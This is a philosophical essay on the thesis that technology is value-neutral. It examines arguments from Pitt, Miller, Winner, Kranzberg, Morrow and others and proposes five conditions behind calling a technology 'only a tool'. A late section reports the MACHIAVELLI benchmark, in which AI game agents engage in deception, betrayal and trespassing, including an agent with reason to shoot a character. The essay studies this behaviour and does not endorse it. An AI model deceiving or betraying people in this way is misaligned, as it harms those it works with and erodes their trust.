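# Is technology neutral? Five conditions and whether modern systems meet them

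## What it means to call technology neutral

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves and that moral judgement applies only to their uses. The usual example is a knife. One person uses it to peel an apple for someone who is starving, and another uses it to commit murder. According to the thesis, the praise and the blame belong to those two people, and the knife is only an instrument in both cases. The philosopher Miller uses this example in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, where his version of the thesis covers politics as well as morals.

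Many people think the thesis is too obvious to need an argument. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS began with nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Miller reports, however, that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis. Its fullest defence comes from Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. The debate continues in *The Ethics of Technology*, where Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess an exchange between Pitt and David Morrow over values and moral responsibility.

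(Lawyers also speak of "technology neutrality", but they mean the principle that rules should favour no technical means over another, so that a law on contracts, say, treats a signature on paper and one on a screen alike.)

### Four claims under one word

"Technology is neutral" can mean at least four different things, and people slide between them within a single conversation:

- Artifacts contain no values. Take a kitchen knife apart and there is steel, an edge and a handle, and nothing that favours cooking over killing.
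- A technology serves good and bad ends equally well. A hammer drives a nail and breaks a skull with the same ease.
- A technology's effects depend only on its users. A satellite signal guides a missile or a pizza courier, according to who is receiving it.
- The makers of a technology bear no responsibility for its use. A cutler owes nothing to the victim of a stabbing.

Pitt's own formulation is the claim about contents, that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". The knife is a persuasive example because all four claims seem true of it. For other objects, some of the claims can be true while others are false. A thumbscrew may contain no values, but it serves torture far better than it serves anything else. A petrol engine emits carbon dioxide whether it is driving an ambulance or a getaway car, so part of its effect doesn't depend on the driver's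 purpose. And a cutler who sells a knife to a man who has just announced whom he means to stab has done something wrong, even if the knife itself contains no values.

So an argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. The most influential of these mistaken inferences in public debate goes from "the object contains no values" to "the people who made it are not to blame". The cutler example shows that this inference fails, but Heyndels notes that developers can use the neutrality thesis to make it.

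*Interpreting the notion that technology is value-neutral* (1998) identifies three senses in which the thesis might be true: a technology is neutral towards its possible uses and ends, neutral before anybody acts, and neutral as a piece of knowledge, much as the core of a science might be. All three treat a technology as a mere possibility, abstracted from every particular society, although nobody ever encounters a technology in that condition. The paper concludes that this abstraction places the responsibility for putting technology to work squarely on human beings.

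The neutrality claim also varies in strength. Heyndels reads Pitt as saying that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. This is a claim about necessity, so one value-laden artifact would refute it, and strictly speaking, so would the mere possibility of one. Critics can accept that any number of actual objects are value-free and still reject the thesis. Heyndels also mentions a weaker version, on which artifacts do embody values but always conflicting ones that cancel out, though he doubts that it makes sense to add up values this way. In ordinary conversation, people usually mean something more like a rule of thumb, that most technologies can be used for good or ill, and a single counterexample hardly weakens it. Quite a lot of the philosophical literature therefore refutes a claim that people don't usually make in conversation.

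### Artifact, type and system

The word "technology" is as ambiguous as "neutral". Recent philosophical work mostly uses "technology" to mean a technological artifact, a material object that people made on purpose to perform some function, such as a bridge, a car or a dike. But one can ask whether a single artifact is neutral or whether the whole type is. Miller takes this distinction from the political scientist Langdon Winner, who argued that the features that give an artifact its values may belong to the type or only to the individual artifact. If someone welds a gun mount onto a car, that car may no longer be neutral, but this doesn't make cars in general any less neutral.

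A large technical system is broader than a type, because it combines hardware, people and organisations to do what people could not do unaided. In *Technology and History*, the historian of technology Kranzberg (1986) gives the automobile as his prime example of how one successful invention leads to others. It brought roads and highways, garages, parking lots, traffic signals, parking meters, and rubber and petroleum industries. Drawing on his colleague Thomas Hughes, he adds that when one component of such a system changes, other parts have to change too for the system to keep working.

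The thesis can be plausible at one of these levels and implausible at another. A driver decides whether tonight's trip is a hospital visit or a burglary, but no driver decides what the road network is for or whether the shops will be within walking distance of the houses. Some systems also seem to need a particular kind of authority to run at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* cites Winner's examples of railroads and nuclear energy, which both appear to require rather authoritarian management whatever the trains carry and whoever uses the electricity.

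Heyndels suspects that philosophers stick to artifacts partly because the neutrality thesis is much harder to defend for systems. I think he is right about the difficulty, but showing that a system isn't neutral does little to refute the thesis about artifacts. A system includes the people who run it, and people have values, so Pitt can agree that a railway company has values without conceding anything about rails. Defenders who argue from knives and critics who argue from systems can therefore both be right about their own examples.

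### Between instrumentalism and determinism

The neutrality thesis fits most naturally with instrumentalism, the view that technology is a means to whatever ends people choose. Lin (2024), in *A Study Based on Science and Technology Neutral Theory*, names Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed Harvard's programme on technology and society, as a representative of this view. According to Lin, Mesthene held that a technology's impacts and purposes are not inherent in it but depend on what people do with it. Lin also quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers as saying that "technology is only a means, it is not good or evil in itself".

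Jaspers had earlier seen technology as a threat to authentic human existence, but FutureLearn describes how his view changed in books of 1949 and 1958. He later reasoned that technology cannot generate its own goals, so human beings must supply them and answer for what they make of technology. Here neutrality increases human responsibility, whereas the arms dealer hopes it will remove responsibility. Mesthene wrote in a 1969 essay, quoted in Grinnell College's *Evolution of Technology* (2014), that any given technological development "is likely to have both positive and negative effects". If the bad effects tend to arrive with the good ones, users are not simply choosing between them, so Mesthene's position differs from the claim that effects depend only on users.

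Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people choose. The thinker usually associated with it is Jacques Ellul, from France. *ellul on the abuse alignment problem* (Boucher, 2023) reproduces passages in which Ellul claims that technique evolves "in a purely causal way", with earlier technical elements combining to form new ones and no plan for human good guiding the process. He also claims that "there is no difference at all between technique and its use". In his view, a person can use a technique as it should be used or leave it alone, but has no further moral choice about using it well.

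This claim is plainly false of a kitchen knife, but Ellul thought the knife was the wrong thing to look at. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he held that the ethical problem arises only for the technical system as a whole, and that learning to do good with this or that technique "does not much matter". He and someone who defends the knife as neutral are therefore mostly talking about different things. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it "unjust and superficial" to describe Ellul as a simple prophet of doom, and finds a message of freedom and hope in his wider work.

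A determinist can also believe that technology is neutral, although the debate usually treats neutrality as an instrumentalist view and determinism as the opposite of instrumentalism. Someone could think that nobody steers the growth of technology and also that its products are morally neutral. Teaching notes from Aberystwyth University report that belief in neutrality often accompanies determinism, and cite Michael Shallis, who thought that accepting neutrality "means accepting the technological imperative". One reading of his point is that if nothing about a device can be objectionable, nothing about it can be a reason not to build it.

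In 1985, Kranzberg presented his fellow historians with a set of "laws" that he called truisms. The first is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings. His main example is the insecticide DDT, which farmers and health officials used against crop pests and disease-carrying insects, but which also turned out to threaten the food chain of birds and fish. Rich countries banned it because they could afford substitutes, while India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500.

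The example shows how both halves of the remark can be true. Whether DDT did more good than harm depended on how much malaria a country had and what else it could afford, so the chemical by itself is neither good nor bad. But its persistence in the environment is a property of the compound, whatever the person spraying it intended.

Eric Schatzberg complains in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018) that Kranzberg's explanation amounts to little more than the familiar idea of unintended consequences. He proposes a bolder reading, in which "technology" means a form of human action, and human action always carries values, some good and some evil. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* takes the remark more literally, to mean that technology always has an effect, and that other things, including good institutions, determine whether the effect is helpful or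 harmful. Kranzberg's own examples are all about consequences, so this reading seems closer to what he meant. Read this way, his remark contradicts the claim that effects depend only on users, but it does not affect Pitt's claim about contents. Ellul wrote almost the same sentence, that technical development is "neither good, bad, nor neutral", even though one of the Gifford Lectures lists Kranzberg among technology's optimists.

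### What hangs on the answer

The debate over neutrality is partly about blame. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of the ill effects of what they create. Miller gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters. Speer later admitted that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". Pitt worries instead that people who deny neutrality will blame the machine for what they themselves did. People could misuse either position in these ways, but that doesn't settle whether the thesis is true.

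Refuting the thesis would also not settle who is to blame, because even a thoroughly value-laden device may have no single designer who is clearly at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to act, knowledge and a causal role as three ordinary conditions for holding an individual responsible, and notes that individual engineers often fail to meet them. Managers and markets constrain engineers, the consequences of their work are hard to predict, and the chain from research to product is long.

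The claim that only uses are good or bad is also used to argue that the law should punish bad uses and leave design and sale alone. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes the American National Rifle Association arguing from "people kill people" to no gun control, and counters with the idea that a society where guns circulate freely is a different place from one that strictly controls them. The argument is weaker than it looks even if technology is neutral, since a legislator who is sure that a rifle contains no values can still ban it because of what buyers will foreseeably do with it.

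Miller replies that foreseeable misuse is a weaker reason, because the legislator must weigh it against the good uses, whereas nobody should ever build an object that embodies evil. He imagines a world in which most people have become flesh-eating zombies and the rest are considering death camps with gas chambers. If the neutrality thesis is true, building the chambers may be acceptable in that emergency, but if it is false, they are evil in themselves and nobody should build them even then. The two reasons may differ less in practice than he suggests, since weighing the uses leads to the same decision whenever nearly every likely use is monstrous. They differ most for technologies with large benefits and large harms, which are the ones people mostly argue about.

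In such arguments, "it is only a tool" is usually meant to reassure. The historian Lynn White Jr. expressed the same idea when he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". Kranzberg answered that an open door is an invitation, and asked who decides which doors to open and whether someone who has gone through can turn back. Whether the reassurance holds depends on the answers to such questions, and five conditions cover most of them: people can decline the technology without unbearable hardship; they can foresee its important effects well enough to choose; they can limit its harms and recover from them; its benefits exceed its harms; and people decide what it does and can stop or correct it.

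## Whether an object can carry values of its own

An embodied value is a value that an artifact promotes because of its design, whoever uses it. A speed bump may be an example, since it slows ambulances as well as joyriders, whether or not the drivers care about safety. Pitt and his critics disagree about whether the object itself holds a value or only has a predictable effect.

### Pitt's argument

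Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artifacts embody values in a non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts either embody no values at all or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt spends most of his effort on premise 2. His target is a well-known story about the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built road bridges too low for buses in order to keep black people away from a beach. Pitt imagines the blueprint of such a bridge and asks where on it the value is. The number for the bridge's height is only a distance, and the blueprint contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, that nobody calls a value. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement,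 and asks about the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

Pitt also asks whose values an object would carry. At Virginia Tech, the university president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, a player may see a step towards a professional career, and a student may see everything that is good about the place. Pitt doesn't trust consequences as a guide to an object's values either. If bus makers had responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses, the bridges would have let in the people Moses wanted to keep out.

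The "trivial sense" in the conclusion comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis without considering which mistake would be worse. Miller gives the example of a cheap new method of casting concrete ceilings. Engineers who care more about safety will demand more evidence before adopting it than those who care more about cost, so the ceiling reflects how they weighed safety against cost. Pitt accepts this but points out that every human decision reflects the values of whoever made it, so if this is all the critics mean, their claim is not specific to technology.

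### Miller's attack on both premises

Miller objects that premise 1 confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Pitt doesn't defend the premise explicitly, so Miller looks for a defence in Pitt's other commitments. One is pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a tangible difference to people's lives. The other is Pitt's definition of a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. If values work by motivating people, presumably people must be able to recognise them.

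Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for telling states of affairs apart and ranking some above others. He says he can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics. He also imagines a blind woman who values excellence in archery and collects the memorabilia of great archers. She may be unable to recognise a good archer, but the archer is still excellent. Pitt's definition comes close to settling the dispute in advance, because concrete obviously cannot endorse anything.

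He is right about that last point, but the other two are too weak for his argument. The example of the blind woman shows only that a value needn't be identifiable to everyone, since other people can recognise a good archer. Premise 1 requires only that someone can identify the value. And a bridge doesn't rank states of affairs, just as it doesn't endorse them. Miller's definition allows an object to carry a value, but he still has to show that some object does.

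Miller takes up that task in his attack on premise 2. Designers sometimes write down their values. For example, the design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program name autonomy and gender equity as guiding aims. Miller treats such documents as evidence about the game, and doesn't claim that the value is in the documents themselves. In discussing the stadium, he compares values with money. A five-dollar bill is a five-dollar bill only because people share a belief about it, but that doesn't make it a matter of private opinion. An object's physical features also limit what it can plausibly mean, so a dozen dingy benches beside a pitch could not have become a symbol of prestige.

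Unintended consequences can also be evidence. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Colour film once rendered dark skin poorly, and photo laboratories calibrated their colours against a card showing a white woman. Miller suggests that such failures may reveal tacit judgements about which customers mattered.

A defender of Pitt could object that all this is reasoning, not observation. Miller answers that observation in science depends on reasoning too. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. This is a good answer to Pitt's questions about colour and weight, since nobody has seen the colour of an electron either. But physicists with different politics agree about electrons, whereas Miller admits that the theories needed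 to find values are normative. People who disagree about morals may therefore keep disagreeing about which values the camera carries.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long objects last. A decision about a building outlives the people who made it and the opinions they held. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms, and making it accessible to disabled people now would mean digging much of it up. As of 2015, a thirty-year-old Commodore Amiga computer still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, because a replacement would have cost at least $1.5 million. These examples show that design decisions matter more than many others. But Pitt could agree that the subway's stairs will shut people out for another century and still deny that they contain a value.

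### The bench with bars

Miller also proposes that an artifact may be said to embody a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

Some city benches have high bars that divide them into single seats. The bars keep people from lying down, which prevents homeless people from sleeping there. This function is value-laden because it prioritizes keeping the bench free of sleepers over giving someone a place to sleep. The bars are also necessary for this function to be effective, since people could easily ignore a sign asking them not to lie down.

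The hard part of applying the principle is deciding which other justifications are reasonable, and this takes some moral judgement. A bar can also be an armrest, which helps someone with bad knees to stand up. That explanation is quite plausible for a bench with one low rest at each end, but not for one with a tall steel hoop between every pair of seats. A council might say instead that the bars reduce cleaning costs, and people would then have to argue over whether this is a separate reason or the same one put more politely. Miller intends the principle only as a sufficient condition, and he thinks the HP camera and the colour film embody values even though they don't satisfy it.

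Pitt could still reply that the value came from the council and that the bench is only steel and wood. But the person who wants to sleep on the bench is one of its users, and the bars stop him from lying down regardless of his purposes. They will keep doing so even if voters elect a kinder council, until someone removes them. This refutes the claim that a technology's effects depend only on its users, even if Pitt is right that the bench itself contains no values.

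### The sea dike and the knife

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, tried to specify which kind of value an artifact could have. According to Miller's account, they required that an embodied value be due to the object's own physical properties. A rare stamp may be valuable, but rarity isn't a physical property of the stamp, so the stamp doesn't embody that value. They then combined two distinctions. A value is extrinsic if it depends on some outside framework of evaluation, and otherwise it is intrinsic. It is instrumental if people want the thing as a means to something else, and otherwise it is final. Miller illustrates the four combinations:

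| | Final | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Wisdom | Education |
| Extrinsic | Holiness | Fashionableness |

Holiness is extrinsic because an object that is holy in one religion may be nothing special in another. It is final because believers don't value the object merely as a way of getting something else. Fashionableness also depends on an outside standard, but people want it in order to be attractive.

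Kroes and van de Poel argue that any values in technology must be extrinsic and final. Miller illustrates why they must be extrinsic with a gun floating in outer space, which has no value at all because there is nobody to threaten with it and nobody to judge its value. If aliens it cannot harm found the gun, it still wouldn't have the values for them that it arguably has for us. The values must also be final because merely instrumental value is too easy to find, as nobody disputes that a knife is useful.

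Their main example is a sea dike, whose function is to protect against flooding. They think this function is hardly distinct from the value of safety from flooding, so the dike embodies that value. A knife embodies no such value, because its function, cutting, is clearly separate from the final values someone might achieve by it, such as feeding a hungry person.

Part of this contrast comes from describing the knife by what it physically does and the dike by the result people want from it. The dike looks much more like the knife if we describe it as a bank that keeps water on one side, because a bank that protects one village can send the flood into the village across the river. The remaining difference is one of degree, since people want knives for hundreds of purposes and dikes for very few.

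It is also unclear whether the dike's value belongs to the object or to its function. If a storm piled up a sandbank with exactly the shape and strength of a dike, the people behind it would be just as safe, although nobody designed it for safety. If the physical object alone carried the value, the sandbank would carry it too. The function alone isn't enough either, since a straw dike has the same intended function but protects nobody. The value seems to require both, and Kroes and van de Poel accept something close to this when they write of artifacts "as objects with a function". Pitt can correctly reply that functions come from people, but this doesn't show that the object is neutral once it has its function, because the dike's height makes people safe whatever they think about it.

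### Low bridges and nuclear weapons

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner makes two claims about power and authority. The first is that a particular design can settle a political question in a community. The second is that some technologies require a particular political order, or at least fit it much better than they fit others.

Moses's bridges are Winner's famous example of a design that settles a question. About two hundred overpasses cross the parkways on Long Island, and some have as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Winner, who relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Moses had them built low so that white people with cars could drive to Jones Beach but poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, could not take the parkway. Moses also vetoed a proposed railway extension to the beach.

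In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found the evidence for this motive very thin. It consists of two conversations Caro had, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the rest. Joerges knew of no source from the time. People could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads, and Long Island had had a railway since 1877. Above all, parkways across the United States excluded buses and other commercial vehicles. Joerges mentions only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses therefore had little reason to pay for bridges that buses could pass under. Joerges still calls him an "undemocratic scoundrel".

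Later evidence is mixed. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. The ban on buses can't explain this if the other parkways had the same ban, but cost might. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson as saying that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design gave cost as the reason. It adds that in 1937 a bus company was running several daily routes from Flushing to Jones Beach.

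So nobody has proved or ruled out the racist motive. This is awkward for Miller, who assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story is true. His principle gives no reason to say that a bridge embodies racism if the bridge has another reasonable justification, and a cheaper bridge on a road closed to buses has one.

In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to two critics, Joerges explains that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. He does draw a broader conclusion, that the power people attribute to things really comes from rules about who may use them, but this goes too far. Even if a legislature lifted the ban on buses, a twelve-foot bus would still not fit under a nine-foot arch, whatever Moses intended. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* describes a bus full of high school students that ran into one of the low bridges on the Southern State.

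Winner's argument also doesn't depend on bad intentions. He notes that American buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had long neglected them. He also discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by one estimate mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The harvester still favoured big growers, although this partly depended on who could get credit, and small farmers might have done better by sharing a machine.

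One of Winner's examples supports Pitt. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. After three years, the union was gone and McCormick had abandoned the machines. His purpose is much better documented than Moses's, but it was his purpose in buying the machines, and another owner could have bought the same ones in the hope of making cheaper castings.

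The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case for the claim that some technologies require a political order. By "required" he means practically necessary, as a car requires wheels. He argues that the bomb is so lethal that it must be controlled by a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command, whether the country that owns it is a democracy or a dictatorship. He distinguishes this from weaker cases such as solar power, whose advocates say only that it suits a decentralised, democratic society, not that it requires one.

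The need for hierarchy comes from the bomb together with the wish that nobody set it off by mistake or without permission. Winner similarly notes that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, while a ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker. But practically every government wants to avoid an accidental explosion, so none of them can safely let a village assembly run its bomb. Pitt may be right that the warhead contains no values, but its owners have no real choice about the hierarchy, and someone who thinks that effects depend only on users has to explain why.

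### The gun and the person holding it

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objects to Pitt's slogan that guns don't kill people. According to Verbeek's mediation theory, a technology stands between people and the world and shapes both. He writes that a gun "constitutes the person holding the gun as a potential gunman" and makes the other person a potential victim. He concludes that when someone gets shot, the agency lies in the gun and the shooter together, not in either alone. He adds that this doesn't deny human responsibility.

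Verbeek's method is phenomenology, the analysis of experience, and Miller objects that experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt "like carrying a heavy broomstick". Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager, wrote that it "had been like becoming a superhero", and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Miller asks which experience is supposed to show what a gun is. He doubts that mediation theory will persuade anyone whose experience was different, though he doesn't reject the theory.

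The objection works against claims about how guns make people feel, but not against Verbeek's simpler observation that a gun makes specific actions possible. During those three years, Miller could have killed someone from across a street, which he couldn't have done with a broomstick, and his boredom didn't change that. Researchers can study how such possibilities change behaviour without asking anyone what it is like to carry a rifle.

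### Morrow's argument from costs

David Morrow makes an argument of this kind. According to the IEET essay, he defines a technology as neutral if it can have bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance, and good consequences on balance only when its users are at least minimally decent or ignorant. To refute the claim that technology is neutral, Morrow needs a technology that does harm even when used by decent people who know what they are doing.

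He assumes that people roughly weigh the benefits of an action against its drawbacks. Much of what technology does is make some actions easier. His harmless example is a woman who likes musicals and lives three hours from New York. A trip to Broadway takes her about nine hours in all, so she goes to the local theatre. If a fast train cuts the trip to about five hours, she may start going to Broadway, even though her taste in musicals hasn't changed and the train has no values inside it.

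The harmful cases have the same structure, and overfishing is the clearest. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground. An extra day at sea brings a boat fish worth $100 but reduces future catches by $300, a loss the ten boats share equally at $30 each. If the day costs the fisherman $90 in time and effort, he would lose $20 (100 − 90 − 30), so he stays home. If better equipment cuts the cost of the day to $20, he would come out $50 ahead, so he goes. The other nine fishermen make the same calculation. When all ten boats go out, each makes $80 that day and loses $300 in future catches.

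In this example, which uses invented numbers, the equipment made a choice attractive to people who were no greedier than before. That choice is harmless if one boat makes it but ruinous if they all do. Morrow thinks something similar happens within a single life, where technology makes instant pleasures easier to get, so people find it harder to save money or practise an instrument.

One reply is that the fishermen are to blame, since they know about the fish. Morrow answers that none of them wants anything that is wrong in itself, and that designers have no right to assume people will be saints. The essay accepts this only in part, because a fisherman who understands the problem and goes out anyway does seem to deserve some blame, as does a philosopher who spends a working afternoon watching television. The essay also suggests that the clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to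 establish, because people can be at fault for what they didn't bother to find out.

Even if everyone involved is a little guilty, Morrow has shown that the same fishermen, with the same characters, would have left the fish alone if their equipment had been worse. If the guilt was there all along, it can't explain the difference. His argument is also compatible with everything Pitt says about contents, because it requires only that prices influence behaviour. Technology can also shift behaviour towards the good. Cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota, for instance, and cheaper medicines are easier to distribute widely.

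### Whether AI systems are different

Pitt argues that bridges and razors have no values because they don't decide anything. On his account, a value ranks states of affairs and motivates someone to act on the ranking, and a bridge does neither. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, accept this account but argue that it allows AI agents to have values. These systems pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, ranking the available options and acting on the ranking. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had winning as its preferred state of affairs and chose its moves accordingly. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that a system that can rank board positions can also rank options by how honest or harmful they are.

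On this view, a machine has values of its own only if it has an internal model that sorts options by their moral desirability and reliably guides what it does. A cash machine doesn't qualify, because although it gives accurate balances, it has no representation of honesty and only follows its instructions. A system that does qualify need not be conscious or a moral agent in the full human sense.

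The evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions, and the benchmark's labels record killing, stealing, deception and other kinds of wrongdoing. One set of agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for progress in the game. Some of these agents also had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements. It scored each possible action for immorality, and a bad score lowered the reward the agent expected from that action. Other agents ran on GPT-4, and some received a written instruction to be kind and not to lie, steal or harm others.

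The agent with the conscience did better than the version without one in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The instructed GPT-4 agent was slightly worse in deception and better in everything else. The best-behaved agent had also been told to ignore the game's achievements, some of which players can earn only by being cruel.

Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that these systems reliably uphold the values built into them. Their own evidence is against this for honesty, one of the values they name, because both methods slightly increased deception or failed to reduce it. They suggest this may be because the benchmark counts white lies, which the everyday judgements in the training data don't clearly condemn, but they had no access to that data and could not check.

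The artificial conscience also supports the conclusion better than the instruction to GPT-4 does, because it is part of the agent and keeps affecting its choices whatever the player wants. Whoever writes the instruction to GPT-4 can delete it or write the opposite, and a system that is kind or cruel depending on that text is rather like a knife.

They also overstate what is at stake when they write that value alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values) would be conceptually impossible if Pitt were right. The work could continue, because Pitt could agree that engineers can make a system behave honestly and deny only that the honesty belongs to the system.

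Philosophers also disagree about whether an embodied value has to be intended. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that Ibo van de Poel, one of the two philosophers behind the dike example, thinks it does, while Michael Klenk and Fabio Tollon think it is enough that the design makes the outcome likely. Swoboda and Lauwaert take no side, because the designers in their examples intended the moral behaviour. But they call the agents without a conscience "value-free", which contradicts their own argument. In one of the games, a masked hunter, Sir Percy Renfrew, corners the player at gunpoint, and eliminating him counts as an achievement. An agent trained only on achievements therefore has a reason to shoot him. It ranks that outcome above the others and acts on the ranking, which is all they require of a system with values, even though its developers rewarded it only for doing well in the game.

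## What the five conditions are conditions for

People who call a technology "only a tool" usually take all five conditions for granted. Stated exactly, they are these:

| Condition | What it requires | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optionality | People can decline the technology at a bearable cost | Can anyone say no? |
| Predictability | People can foresee its important effects well enough to choose by | Do they know what they are choosing? |
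| Manageable risk | People can keep its harms within bounds and recover from them | What happens when something goes wrong? |
| Net gain | Its benefits exceed its harms, on a stated way of counting them | Is it worth having? |
| Human control | Human decisions settle what it does, and people can stop or correct it | Who decides what it does? |

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) asks when a society may introduce a technology it has little practical experience with. Ibo van de Poel, one of the philosophers behind the sea dike example, started from three codes for experiments on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. He then adapted the results to technology, where it is often impossible to identify everyone at risk and some of the risks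 are unknown.

His sixteen conditions include a close counterpart to each of the five above. They require that people receive information and can withdraw, that someone contains the harm and reverses it if possible, that it is reasonable to expect social benefits, and that someone is able and willing to stop the experiment. But he also requires a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, which the five conditions leave out. A factory could produce a large net gain with manageable risks even if one town earned the wages and another breathed the smoke.

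Other lists are shorter. *Ethical principles for assessing new technologies* (2019) has three principles. The first is that a technology must contribute to some human good, such as health or friendship. These lists are about whether a technology is acceptable, which is a different question from whether it is neutral.

### A helmet and an even balance

Suppose a bicycle helmet works about as well as its buyers hope. A cyclist can leave it at home, knows what it is for, runs little risk by wearing it, gains some protection, and decides when to put it on. The helmet meets all five conditions, yet its whole design serves safety, as the sea dike's does. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, critics of neutrality must show that a design by itself gives good reason to expect effects in line with some value. The helmet's foam and strap give good reason to expect more safety, so meeting the five conditions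 doesn't make a technology value-free.

A defender of neutrality might answer that the helmet protects a bank robber escaping by bicycle as well as it protects a nurse on her way to work. This makes the helmet neutral between their purposes, but not between whether they are injured or unhurt.

A technology whose harms exactly equal its benefits fails the net gain condition, but it is neutral in the most literal sense, because it leaves the world neither better nor worse. *The Perspectives of Democratic Decision-Making in the Information Society* (2016) describes a similar view, "net-neutralism", the conviction that information technology brings democracy opportunities and risks in equal measure. So net gain isn't necessary for neutrality. It even conflicts with neutrality in this sense, since a technology with a clear net gain is good on balance.

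Net-neutralists want decisions that increase the technology's opportunities and reduce its risks, so they don't conclude that governments should leave it alone either. Their position makes sense because if large benefits and large harms cancel out, removing half the harms makes the technology valuable overall.

Human control and neutrality are also separate questions. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, arranges theories of technology in a chart with one question on each axis:

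| | Technology develops autonomously | People control its development |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| Technology is value-laden | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Substantivism, whose most famous representative is Martin Heidegger, holds that anyone who adopts technology also adopts a way of life devoted to efficiency and power. Feenberg defends critical theory. He thinks technologies carry values but that people could choose different ones by making design more democratic. His chart is about steering technology as a whole, which is much harder than switching off one machine, but control and neutrality are separate questions for a single device too. For example, a torturer has complete control over a thumbscrew, but that doesn't make it neutral.

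### The argument for governing use

The five conditions give better support to a policy of governing how technology is used and leaving the technology itself alone. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on disagreements in AI ethics, sets out this position using the example of a fairness algorithm, which can produce unfair results if someone misspecifies the groups it should protect. The paper concludes that restricting such technology may make little sense, and that people should monitor and constrain its applications instead. Seen & Unseen's *tech has changed its no longer natural or neutral* describes the same inference, from the neutrality of a hammer to the view that only the consequences of use matter.

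Neutrality alone doesn't justify this policy, as the example of the rifle ban showed. With the five conditions as premises, the argument is stronger. What follows is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any defender:

1. People can decline the technology, so they have a choice (optionality).
2. They know enough about its effects to choose sensibly (predictability).
3. The technology does what they choose (human control).
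4. If someone chooses badly, people can limit the damage and put it right (manageable risk).
5. The technology does more good than harm, so having it available is better than not having it (net gain).
6. So the law should govern how people use the technology and leave the technology itself alone.

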